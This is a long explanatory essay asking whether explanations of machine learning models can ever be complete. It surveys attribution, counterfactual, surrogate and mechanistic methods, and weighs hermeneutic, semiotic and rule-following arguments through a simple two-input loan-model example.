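# Can explanations of machine learning models ever be complete?

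## What a complete explanation would be

An explanation of a machine learning model is an account, in words, numbers or a simpler model, of why the model produces its outputs. People want explanations for different reasons. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's software wants to know which factors led to the rejection. A doctor wants to know which symptoms led a program to suggest flu before she treats a patient for it. An engineer wants to know whether a program did well in testing for reasons that will also apply outside the tests. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to produce these explanations. Whether any of them can be complete depends on what "complete" means, and researchers have used the word in several incompatible ways.

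### A black box with readable weights

Explaining a program used to be easier, because people wrote the rules. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. In machine learning, engineers instead start with a program full of adjustable numbers, run examples through it, and let a training procedure adjust the numbers until the outputs fit the examples. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, engineers call these numbers weights. Each weight sets how strongly one neuron, a small unit of the network, acts on another. Activations are the values the neurons take when the network processes a particular input.

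As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers with a network's file know its whole formal specification, including every weight. They can compute its output for any input, repeat an experiment perfectly and alter any part at any moment. Biologists have nothing like that access to a cell. Even with this access, researchers typically do not know how the network does what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this gap using terms from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Researchers know the implementation (the multiplications and additions) but not the algorithm (the procedure those operations carry out and the input features it works on).

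Size makes this worse. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about fifty million learned numbers and performs about ten billion arithmetical operations to classify one picture. So "black box" here means that nobody can follow the computation, even when they can see all of it. Many models are also black boxes in the ordinary sense, because the companies that own them keep them secret. How much of a model people can understand is still open to dispute. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a research essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, is that people can now understand most neurons in current models, which is far more than the field believed a few years ago.

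### Ways of explaining a model

Suppose a lender's model looks at two facts about an applicant: whether her income is high and whether her credit history is long. It approves her if at least one is true and refuses her otherwise.

| Income | Credit history | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| high | long | approve |
| high | short | approve |
| low | long | approve |
| low | short | refuse |

We can understand this model without any explanation method. Researchers devised those methods for models with hundreds or thousands of inputs and no rule that anyone wrote down, but a small model makes it easy to see what each method produces.

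Feature attribution gives each input feature (income, a pixel, a word) a share of the credit for an output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of contributions, one per input feature, relative to a neutral baseline such as an all-black image. If the baseline for the lender is an applicant with neither qualification, then income gets all the credit for the approval of an applicant with a high income and a short history. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey dozens of such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. One such assumption is what it means for a feature to be absent.

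A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to be different. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that she would have got the loan on £45,000. Ideally, the counterfactual changes as little as possible about her. The applicant doesn't need a description of the inside of the model. Wachter and colleagues add that several counterfactuals can be true at once. For example, the applicant refused by the two-input lender would have succeeded with either a high income or a long credit history.

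Another approach is to build a simpler model that stands in for the complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a much-used method of this type, LIME. It makes many altered copies of an input (a text with some words deleted, or a picture with patches greyed out), runs the original model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the copies that are most like the original input. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

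L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

where L measures how badly *g* matches the original model *f* in the neighbourhood π of the input, and Ω(*g*) measures how complicated *g* is. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and got 94 per cent of unseen messages right. The explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. Nobody would have learnt that from the score.

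Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover the algorithm a trained network carries out from its weights and activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as reverse engineering: researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, test it, and return to the earlier steps if it fails. One success it cites involves a small network that had learnt modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). The network used a method based on Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect. Researchers in this field have often aimed for a complete explanation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic historically aimed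 to fully understand the mechanisms of its models, but has moved over the past year towards safety work with nearer-term benefits.

These methods also differ in how much they try to explain. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a taxonomy of the field, separates local explanations, which cover one decision, from global ones, which cover the whole model. The lender's model would have refused the applicant with a high income and a short credit history if her income had been low, while a longer history would have made no difference. A local explanation of her approval can therefore correctly leave out credit history. But an applicant with a low income and a long history is approved only because of that history, so her explanation would be false if applied to the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter globally may not matter for a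 given case, and vice versa.

### Four senses of "complete"

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant the model's whole rule, which is to approve anyone with a high income or a long credit history. Whether that is a complete explanation depends on which of four things she wants.

The rule is *exact*, meaning it gives the model's output correctly on every input. She can check this against the four rows of the table. The shorter statement "the model approves people with high incomes and refuses everyone else" is not exact. It gets three of the four rows right, which would be a good score for many purposes, but it is wrong about the applicant with a low income and a long history, who may be the person asking for the explanation.

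An explanation leaves *no remainder* if it accounts for every part of the computation that affects the output. Suppose one lender's program checks income first and looks at credit history only when income is low. Another's gives a point for a high income and a point for a long history, adds them up, and approves anyone with at least one point. The rule "approve anyone with a high income or a long credit history" is exact for both programs, but it leaves a remainder because it doesn't show whether the program does any adding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction for neural networks. In their terms, an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the steps inside the model. An explanation that leaves no remainder will normally be exact too, since a reader could use it to compute the output, but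 it has to get each part right because small errors can add up to a wrong decision.

*Uniqueness* means that no incompatible explanation passes the same tests equally well. "Approve if income is high or history is long" and "refuse only if income is low and history is short" are compatible because they are two wordings of one rule. The refused applicant's two counterfactuals are also compatible, since both are true and each describes a different route to a loan. Explanations can conflict when they make claims about the program's steps. Suppose two outsiders can only submit applications and see the decisions. One concludes that the program checks income first, and the other that it adds up points. They cannot both be right, but both accounts fit all four rows and there is no fifth kind of applicant to test, so each account is exact but not unique. Reading the program would settle this dispute.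 Whether looking inside a neural network would settle a similar one is much less clear, because researchers first have to decide what the parts are.

An explanation has *finality* when no legitimate question or reinterpretation remains. Suppose the loan applicant receives the program itself, with every line explained. This account is exact, leaves nothing out and has no rival, but she can still ask why the lender lets a long credit history make up for a low income, why it set the threshold for "long" where it did, and whether the rule is fair to people of twenty, who have had no time to build up a history. Gilpin and colleagues suggest that a why-question is answered "when you can no longer keep asking why", and by that test hers has not been answered yet. An engineer might reply that her remaining questions are about the lender and the law, and that the explanation of the *model* is finished.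 Much of the disagreement over complete explanation is about whether that reply is right. An explanation can also satisfy someone without being final. An applicant who hears that a higher income would have got her the loan may go away content, although she could properly have asked whether a longer credit history would have done so too.

### Complete and useless

Gilpin and colleagues' 2018 survey rates explanations on two scales, interpretability and completeness. To be interpretable, an explanation must describe a system's internals simply enough for a person to understand, in terms that mean something to that person. Completeness is how accurately the explanation describes the system's operation, and it increases when people can use the explanation to anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Revealing every mathematical operation and parameter always gives what the survey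 calls a "perfectly complete explanation" of a self-contained program, such as a neural network, but for ResNet this would mean listing ten billion operations to account for one picture.

Gilpin and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to make an explanation both complete and readable. They considered it unethical to present a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations, and they wanted methods to offer more detail to those who ask for it. Two years earlier, in the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues had already observed that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model itself. They added that users cannot reasonably be expected to understand a prediction when thousands of features contribute to it, even if they can see every weight. They therefore required an explanation to be faithful only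 for inputs close to the one being explained.

Both remarks describe a difficulty, but neither proves that the two qualities must conflict. They don't conflict for the two-input lender, because its rule fits in one line and is never wrong. Whether a short account can match a large model exactly is a mathematical question, and there are separate proofs about it. A fuller explanation also isn't always harder to understand. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth") of the explanations that came with a recommendation system. They found that completeness was important for participants to form an accurate picture of how the system worked.

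Other researchers have used the word differently. In *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), completeness is the extent to which an explanation of one case carries over to others and so covers the model, which is related to exactness. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) links it to whether other explanations of the same prediction might exist, and says that the evaluation techniques of the time could not detect them. That is closer to uniqueness, although another explanation need not be incompatible with the first. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) reserves the term for an explanation that answers why the model gave this output, what would have happened if the input had been different, and why the model gave this output rather than another. Someone could have all three answers and still know very little about the model's weights.

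The most misleading use, for an outsider, is the technical one in feature attribution. There "completeness" is the name of a condition on the shares:

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′),

where *F*(*x*) is the output for the actual input, *F*(*x*′) is the output for the baseline, and the *a*'s are the shares of the *n* inputs. The shares have to add up to the change in output, and that is all. In the words of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), they "give a complete account of function change". Sundararajan and colleagues call the condition a sanity check, and they mention that methods which satisfy it can still divide the credit differently.

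Attributions can meet this condition without distinguishing between lenders that follow different rules. If the applicant with both a high income and a long history is compared with a baseline applicant who has neither, and approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the attributions must sum to 1. A method that treats the two inputs alike therefore gives each a half. A stricter lender that requires both a high income *and* a long history would also approve this applicant and refuse the baseline, so the method would again give each input a half. Both attributions are "complete" and they are identical, but the first lender approves applicants who have just one of the two qualifications, and the stricter lender refuses them.

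### Three positions

There are three main positions on whether an explanation of a model can be complete. The first is that no explanation is final, because whoever receives it has to interpret it in turn, from a standpoint that may later change. The second is that a complete explanation is possible, because a trained network is a finite mathematical object and there is a fact about what it computes and how, which an explanation can capture exactly and in full. The third is that an explanation is complete when it answers the question asked. On this view, an applicant who asks why a lender refused her rather than approved her can have a complete answer, even if an engineer with a different question does not yet have one.

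## The view that interpretation has no final horizon

The claim that no explanation is final predates machine learning. It comes from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, which grew out of reading scripture, laws and ancient texts, and from semiotics, the study of signs. Philosophers in both fields have argued that a person who understands something always has more to understand about it, however careful or clever they are. If they are right, this applies to the explanation of a refused loan as much as to a poem, because the applicant has to interpret the explanation too.

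### Gadamer on understanding

In *Truth and Method* (1975, first published in German in 1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer started from an old rule of reading, that we understand a text as a whole through its parts and each part through the whole. This movement between part and whole is called the hermeneutic circle. To work out what a word in a long Latin sentence means, for example, a learner needs some idea of where the sentence is going, which comes from the words already read. If a later word doesn't fit, the learner changes that guess and goes back over the earlier words.

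Nineteenth-century theorists thought that the circling stopped once the reader had understood the text perfectly. Gadamer, following Martin Heidegger, thought that it never stops, because a reader's guesses depend on the expectations she brings about the subject, the language and what texts of this kind are for. He calls these expectations prejudices, in the literal sense of judgements made beforehand, and he doesn't think that they are all bad, since she could not begin to read without any. She replaces the unsuitable ones as she reads, but she notices a prejudice only when something in the text conflicts with it, so she cannot clear them all away first. Most of them come from her language, her education and her time. Gadamer concludes that people can never become fully aware of their own starting point, however much they reflect, because this limit follows from living in history.

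Gadamer calls the starting point a "horizon", meaning everything an interpreter can see from where she stands. A horizon limits what she sees, but it moves when she moves. Suppose she is reading a Roman law about debt. She has to work out what problem the law solved for the Romans, and she cannot stop being a modern reader while she does it. If she succeeds, she sees the law as an answer to a problem she recognises, and some of her assumptions about debt start to look less obvious. Gadamer calls this a fusion of horizons. He adds that her horizon and the Romans' were never completely separate, since her outlook grew partly out of the past she is studying.

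On this account, understanding is always partial because it comes from a particular standpoint, and always open to revision because that standpoint changes. Gadamer writes that the discovery of a text's true meaning "is in fact an infinite process". Time filters out some errors, and new circumstances bring out meanings that nobody had suspected. He writes that "we understand in a different way, if we understand at all", and doesn't claim that later readers understand better than earlier ones.

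Gadamer's model for this is a judge applying an old statute. She needs to know what it originally meant, but she cannot simply carry out its drafters' intentions, because circumstances have changed since they wrote it. She has to decide what it requires in the case before her. For Gadamer, this decision is part of understanding the statute, not a separate step afterwards. The law still binds her as it binds everyone else, and a competent lawyer can in principle predict what she will decide.

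### Peirce on signs

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who died in 1914, reached a similar conclusion from a theory of signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs* illustrates the theory with a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the sign, and the mole is its object, the thing the sign stands for. The interpretant is the understanding the sign produces in its interpreter, such as a gardener's thought that there are moles under the grass. Many earlier accounts had only the sign and its object. Peirce added the interpretant because he thought nothing signifies anything until it is interpreted.

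In Peirce's writings of the 1860s, every interpretant is also a new sign of the same object. The gardener's thought stands for the moles just as the molehill does, and it can lead to a further thought, perhaps about how much damage they will do. Peirce argued that this chain of signs has no end. A last sign would need an interpretant to be a sign at all, but that interpretant would be a further sign, so the supposed last sign would not be last. If it had no interpretant, it would not be a sign, and then the member before it would have no proper interpretant either, and so on back down the chain. Scholars disagree about whether the endless chain appears only in Peirce's early work or throughout his writings.

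The semiotician Umberto Eco emphasised in *Unlimited Semeiosis and Drift* (1995) that Peirce thought the chain leads somewhere. Peirce wrote that an endless series of representations "may be conceived to have an absolute object as its limit". Similarly, in mathematics, the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … approaches 1 but does not reach it at any step.

Peirce called a habit, a settled readiness to act in a certain way, the final logical interpretant. For example, he defined lithium by listing the steps for obtaining some. A chemist who has learnt to follow those steps has gained an ability rather than another definition. If she described that ability in words, someone would have to interpret them, so a habit stops the process only for a time. Peirce also tied reality to a community of inquirers, describing the real as what information and reasoning would sooner or later lead them to. "Final" therefore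 describes where interpretation would settle, whether or not anyone has reached that point.

### Four readings of one refusal

Suppose the two-input lender refuses an applicant with a low income and a short credit history. The bank runs a feature attribution method on the refusal, using an applicant with a high income and a long credit history as the baseline. The output falls from 1 for the baseline to 0 for the refused applicant, and a method that treats the two inputs alike assigns −½ to each.

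An analyst at the bank has to turn these numbers into a reason. If she knows the rule, she will take them to mean that the applicant lacked two things, either of which would have been enough for a loan. Otherwise, she might wrongly conclude that the applicant has two equal problems and that solving one would get the applicant only halfway to a loan. An analyst who knows the rule writes a letter giving low income and a short credit history as the reasons.

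The applicant is twenty and has not had time to build up a credit history, so she reads the letter as a judgement on her age. She also looks in it for advice and finds little. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022), in *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference*, describe a similar case from a Peircean point of view. A loan system tells an applicant that she would have succeeded if she had been in the same age group but had a higher degree. This may be true of the model, but the degree would take her years. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen argue that explanation is not yet understanding, since attributions and counterfactuals still leave the recipient to weed out implausible suggestions and relate the rest to her own goals. They hope that explanation software could one day do some of this work.

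Our applicant sues for age discrimination, and a court reads the bank's letter. The court treats "short credit history" as a criterion that may put young people at a disadvantage, and asks whether the bank had a good enough reason to use it. Lawyers for other banks then have to work out what the judgment means for their banks' models.

In Peirce's terms, each reading is an interpretant of the one before and a sign for the one after, and all of them concern the same refusal. In Gadamer's terms, each reader brought a question that the previous reader did not have. Nobody could have found the court's question by studying the two halves for longer. But some of these readings are easier to check than others. Anyone can show that the "halfway" reading is mistaken by submitting an application with a high income and a short history, but no such test will settle whether the bank's reason was good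 enough.

### Explanations made in the encounter

The most direct application of these ideas to explainable AI is *Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji, 2026). It objects to three assumptions it finds in most of the field: that the thing to be explained exists inside the model, that researchers can discover it, and that they and their tools have a negligible effect on what they find. The paper draws on Karen Barad, a theorist who extends Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum physics into a general philosophy. Bohr held that whether an experimenter observes a wave or a particle depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad holds that the observer, the instrument and the thing observed all take on their definite forms together. Applied to AI, this means that an explanation comes into being when a particular person uses a particular tool on a model in a particular setting, and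 did not exist in the model beforehand.

Morreale and colleagues also put the contrast in symbols. In the usual picture,

*M*′ = φ(*M*), with φ close to the identity, and *E* = ψ(*M*′).

An explanation tool φ passes on the model *M* almost unchanged, and a person then reads the explanation *E* off the result. In their own picture,

δᵢ = D(*M*, *A*ᵢ, *H*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ).

Each result δᵢ depends jointly on the model, the apparatus *A*, the human *H* and the context *C*. The explanation comes from comparing many such results, and the person who compares them changes in the process. Nobody can compute anything from these equations, because the operation D is defined only by its list of inputs. The equations state the position compactly but don't give an argument for it.

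The argument for this view rests on examples. In a well-known mechanistic interpretability study, researchers replaced a language model's neurons with more readable substitutes called features, and grouped several of these under the label "Michael Jordan". Morreale and colleagues point out that some of these features respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Michael Jordan. This is good evidence that the label was a loose interpretation, but much weaker evidence that there was nothing in the model to find. We can see that the label fits badly only because the features respond to some inputs more than others, whatever anyone calls them.

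The same difficulty affects Morreale and colleagues' positive proposal. They want explainers to compare several explanations, produced by different tools and people, and to give more credit to an explanation when different methods repeatedly converge on it. This convergence is easiest to understand if something about the model makes the methods agree. They can accept this, since *M* is one of the ingredients of D, but then the model constrains its explanations much more than the slogan "emergent, not immanent" suggests.

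Morreale and colleagues illustrate the proposal with an imagined interface for a program that generates music. A developer wants to know how the word "sacred" affects the program's output. She changes the word to "religious" in her request, removes songs from one region from the training data, and asks several people to annotate the results. She might find that organs and choirs appear only when the training data includes that region's songs, and conclude that the program reproduces a colonial idea of sacred music. Nobody has built or tested this interface, and the researchers describe their framework as primarily conceptual. The example is still useful because it combines a finding about organs and choirs, which anyone could check by repeating the experiment, with a conclusion about colonialism. Drawing that conclusion requires some knowledge of history, and another listener might dispute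 it.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a reading of machine learning through Heidegger, makes a related criticism. It accepts that tools such as feature importance reveal what matters within a model's own terms, but argues that better tools of this kind never raise the question of when calculation is the wrong approach. A bank could publish its lending model's exact rule and still owe its customers an answer about whether a rule with two inputs should decide who gets a loan.

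### When knowing why is not enough

People can fully understand a decision and still fail to come to terms with it. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, call the result hermeneutic harm, the emotional and psychological pain of being unable, over a long period, to make sense of something that has happened in one's life. Drawing on psychology, they explain that people have general expectations about how the world works and how others ought to treat them, and that they also form a view of what happened in a particular case. When the two clash, people can try to revise either one, but the clash continues if neither revision works.

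Some of their cases involve poor explanations. A business owner asks her bank why it rejected her loan application, and receives a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. The bank's technical staff then show her some of the model's weights and thresholds, but they cannot tell her precisely how particular parts of her application affected the decision. A better explanation would probably help her. In another version, a bank manager meets her, goes through the application in detail, answers her objections and suggests other sources of credit. Rebera and colleagues think that the owner may now be able to make sense of the refusal, even if she still considers the bank's criteria unfair. The manager's manner also matters, because it shows the owner that the bank takes her seriously.

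Rebera and colleagues describe a case in which no explanation would be enough. A self-driving car calculates that stopping for a pedestrian would cause a pile-up behind it, so it hits and severely injures her instead. She may understand exactly why the car did this and still be unable to accept that a machine weighed her body against other people's cars and decided against her. They conclude that the risk of hermeneutic harm would remain even if researchers solved every problem of transparency.

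The cases are invented, and Rebera and colleagues claim only that AI systems can cause this harm, without estimating how often they do. The cases do show that a correct and comprehensible explanation can leave someone with a serious question, but it doesn't follow that the explanation was incomplete. Rebera and colleagues distinguish making sense of an event from explaining it, and on their account people can stop trying to make sense of an event without having found an explanation. Someone may be at peace with an event after putting it down to bad luck or settling on a coherent but false story. A person's peace of mind is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is complete.

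### Unlimited but not arbitrary

Eco thought that some interpretations are better than others even if interpretation never ends, and he defended Peirce against readers who had used his work to argue otherwise. His main target was the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who had cited Peirce in arguing that signs refer only to further signs and never to a final meaning.

Eco compares this kind of reading with the habits of Renaissance magicians and scholars who believed that hidden resemblances connect everything in the universe. In a chain of resemblances, each item has something in common with the next, but the first and last may have nothing in common. By the time the interpreter reaches the last, she has forgotten the first. Peirce's chains are supposed to add to what we know, rather than only lead to something else. He wrote: "A sign is something by knowing which we know something more."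 The four readings of the refused loan pass this test, because each adds to what we know about the same refusal. A reader who went from "credit history" to history, and from there to Herodotus, would learn nothing more about it.

Eco thinks several things constrain interpretation. An interpreter's purpose makes some connections relevant and others not. The thing being interpreted existed before the interpretation. A community of interpreters can agree on a reading, which may later turn out to be wrong but meanwhile has a better claim than one nobody else accepts. Eco thinks it is often hard to tell whether an interpretation is good but easier to recognise a bad one, though he doesn't think every text has one correct interpretation. He also quotes the remark that being able to do something more does not mean that one has not finished what one was doing, which seems to me the most useful point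 in the whole debate.

An endless chain of signs also doesn't imply endless meaning, because a chain can go on forever within a finite set of signs. If a dictionary defines every word it uses, a reader can look up a word, then the first word of its definition, and so on, without ever having to stop. But the dictionary has a finite number of entries, so the reader must eventually return to a word already looked up, and will then repeat the same circle. Peirce's argument shows at most that there is no last sign, which leaves open whether there is always a new one.

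A follower of Peirce can reply that an interpretant is supposed to develop the sign before it, not merely point to another entry. This describes good interpretation fairly, but the argument about last signs does not prove that such development must always be possible. The number of possible interpretations does not prove it either. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026), which applies Gadamer to generative AI, argues that a definitive interpretation is computationally intractable because there are so many ways to connect features of a work with features of an interpreter's background. But even a very large number is finite, and a definitive interpretation may exist even if no one can feasibly compute it. Gadamer gives a better reason to expect new interpretations: circumstances change, and people come back to old things with new questions.

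### A text that can be rerun

Researchers can experiment on a neural network in a way they can't on a text, and this difference matters for Gadamer's argument. They can change one part of a network and rerun it to see what happens, but they can't rerun the writing of a Roman law with one clause removed to see what the Romans would have done. They can also give the network's file to a critic, who will get the same results regardless of her historical period or upbringing.

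This objection rests on a distinction that Gadamer himself drew. He wrote that we can at least describe, as an ideal, what a perfect knowledge of nature would contain, but that it is senseless to speak of a perfect knowledge of history. He also observed that scientists try to remove the historical element from experience by making their experiments repeatable by anyone. His argument for endless interpretation concerns the human sciences, where the researcher's present interests help determine what the object of study is, whereas a file of weights looks much more like an object of natural science.

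The hermeneutic reply is that an experiment answers only the question somebody thought to ask. Gadamer says that in statistics the facts seem to speak for themselves, but their objectivity depends on whether the questions were legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics* extends the point to science in general, where assumptions that no method can fully control influence which questions researchers choose and which hypotheses they form. Somebody studying a network has to decide which inputs to vary, what to treat as a part, and what to call each part, and the "Michael Jordan" features show how badly the naming can go. I think this reply is correct, but it concedes a good deal. A person's horizon may explain why she asked what the lender does with a high income and a short credit history, but it has no influence on the answer, which is that the lender approves.

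So the argument doesn't rule out exact explanations. The lender's rule gives the correct output in all four cases for every reader, and it will still do so even if people forget what banks were. Nothing in Gadamer or Peirce casts doubt on that, although arguments by Wittgenstein and Quine about rules and reference might. The argument also doesn't show that every explanation must leave part of a model unexplained. The court's question about age discrimination is new, but it doesn't reveal a hidden step in the program.

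The view is also a weaker argument against uniqueness than its supporters sometimes suggest. The analyst, the applicant and the court read the refusal differently, but their readings can all be true together, so they aren't rivals.

The argument does apply to finality. Suppose that in twenty years a legislature forbids lenders to disadvantage recent immigrants, who often have short credit histories in their new country. People will then have a legitimate new question about this refusal, and the complete rule will not be enough to answer it, because the answer also depends on who applied for loans and on what the society has come to regard as unfair. But anyone who has the exact rule can already answer every question about what the model would output, including those nobody has asked yet.

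## The argument from rules and reference

Gadamer and Peirce wrote about how people interpret an explanation, so their arguments allow for an exact explanation, but arguments from the philosophy of language may not. Rémy Demichelis, a philosopher at the University of Turin, uses them in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024) to argue that nobody can state the rule by which a neural network applies a word such as "wolf", because no such rule exists. The article, which appeared in French and then in his own English translation in 2026, concludes that the hope of making algorithms completely explicable is "undoubtedly in vain".

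### Demichelis's case

Demichelis's title is a question his teachers asked him at school. A pupil must already understand a little to answer it, and he thinks engineers are in the same position with neural networks. Neuron 456, for example, holds the number 0.42, but nobody can say what it stands for.

He distinguishes between two words that researchers often use interchangeably. He uses "explainability" for an account as unambiguous as mathematics, and "interpretability" for a partial account that gives some understanding but leaves some doubt about what caused what. LIME gives only interpretability, since it estimates how much each word or pixel mattered. For this reason, he prefers "interpretability" for all such techniques in *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (2024), a shorter companion piece.

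Demichelis argues that explainability is out of reach. An explanation is a model of the original model, and to be useful it must contain less information than the original. The explainer also has to work out what the network's labels refer to, and examples alone can't settle this. A network that has seen wolves only in snow may apply "wolf" to the snow. Finding the network's rule for the word wouldn't settle it either, because a rule doesn't state how to apply it. It needs an interpretation, which can only be another rule, which needs its own interpretation, and so on. People know how to apply words because they learn them through use, in what Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, called language-games, such as a builder calling "slab" and an assistant bringing one. Engineers turned to deep learning because nobody could write down the rules of language. Demichelis concludes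 that it makes no sense to ask for the rules afterwards, and that the network answers as it does because people trained it on examples.

He still thinks a liberal society has to try to interpret AI systems, because they discriminate against people who already suffer injustice. He suspects that theoretical talk about limits often hides "bad faith, laziness, or even complicity". He recommends looking beyond the mechanism to the system's outputs, what the people affected by it notice, and who profits from it.

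### A map the size of the empire

Demichelis bases the claim about missing information on a very short 1946 story by Jorge Luis Borges. In the story, the cartographers of an empire draw a full-scale map that matches the land point for point, and later generations find it useless.

A list of every operation in a network is a map of this sort. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly observes that one could in principle write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. The paper thus questions the usefulness of the unambiguous account while conceding that it exists. Demichelis writes that the reasoning of these systems eludes mathematical formulation. This is true of the concept of a wolf, which nobody can define in pixels, but the calculation that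 a particular network performs on a picture does have a mathematical formulation.

A smaller map doesn't have to contain mistakes, either. The usual map of the London Underground leaves out the streets and distorts distances, but passengers can rely on it for the order of the stations. The lender's two-input rule is also exact, although it leaves a remainder. If the original has a pattern, an account can even be shorter without losing anything. The phrase "the first million square numbers" can replace a list of a million entries, because anyone can rebuild the list from it. Whether a given network has enough pattern for this is a mathematical question, and Borges's story doesn't help answer it.

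Demichelis adds that building rigid rules into a network to make it explainable would destroy the flexibility that makes it useful. This may be true if engineers write the rules before training. But explaining a trained network does not require building rules into it, because training has already set its weights.

### Rabbits and snow

The claim about reference comes from W. V. O. Quine, an American philosopher. In 1960 he imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A speaker points towards a rabbit and says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But as *Concept Alignment* (2024) explains, "gavagai" might equally mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a stage in a rabbit's life, and both fit everything the speaker does. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage.

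The linguist could try asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But he must first translate the speaker's word for "same", and he can always take it to mean "belonging to the same rabbit as", which makes the answers fit rabbit parts again. Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate, meaning that several incompatible dictionaries could fit all of the speakers' behaviour and no further fact makes one of them right.

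Demichelis tells a weaker version of the story, in which "gavagai" might mean the rabbit's ears, its whiskers or the animal in a particular position. A linguist can rule these meanings out by waiting for a rabbit in a different position, or one with its ears out of sight. The linguist here only lacks evidence, whereas no amount of evidence would rule out Quine's candidate meanings.

The snow example involves an ordinary shortage too. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image classifier on twenty photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They had made it bad on purpose to find out whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to twenty-seven graduate students, all with some training in machine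 learning. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only three trusted it, and twenty-five mentioned snow.

The experiment was small and had no comparison group of students who just looked at the pictures twice, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the explanation was right, and the researchers could check it because a husky can stand in snow and a wolf on grass. In Demichelis's main example of inscrutable reference, then, people found out what a network's label was tracking, whereas no photograph could distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

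Part of Quine's problem remains. A researcher can test whether the classifier responds to snow or to any pale area by showing it a husky on white sand, but she can't test whether it responds to snow or to undetached parts of snow, because no picture contains one without the other. For the same reason, choosing between those two descriptions makes no difference to the outputs she would predict, so only her choice of noun is left indeterminate.

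### 125 or 5

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learnt to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 on the order "add 2". When he gets to 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His teacher says she meant him to write 1002, but she didn't think of that step when she gave the order, and her examples fit his continuation as well as hers. She could give him a second rule for applying the first, but he might misapply that as well. Wittgenstein concludes that "interpretations by themselves do not determine meaning". He makes the same point with a table that pairs words with pictures. Arrows can show a reader which way to read across the table, but he may then need a further rule for reading the arrows.

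Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, turned this into a puzzle about arithmetic in 1982. Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. (For everyone there is some number like this, since nobody has done more than finitely many sums.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, called "quus":

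*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both smaller than 57;

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Both 12 plus 10 and 12 quus 10 are 22, and the two functions agree on every other sum she has ever done. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* stresses, the sceptic accepts ordinary arithmetic, in which 68 plus 57 is 125. He asks what fact about her made "plus" her word for addition rather than for quaddition.

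Kripke's sceptic lets a speaker cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind, and argues that none establishes that she means addition by "plus". If she says that she learnt a general rule, he can reinterpret the words of the rule. A popular reply is that she means addition because she is disposed to give the sum when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with this reply. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in. Second, she may be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions determined meaning, 28 would be correct for her. Third, a disposition concerns what she *will* answer, while the meaning of "plus" should determine what she *ought* to answer.

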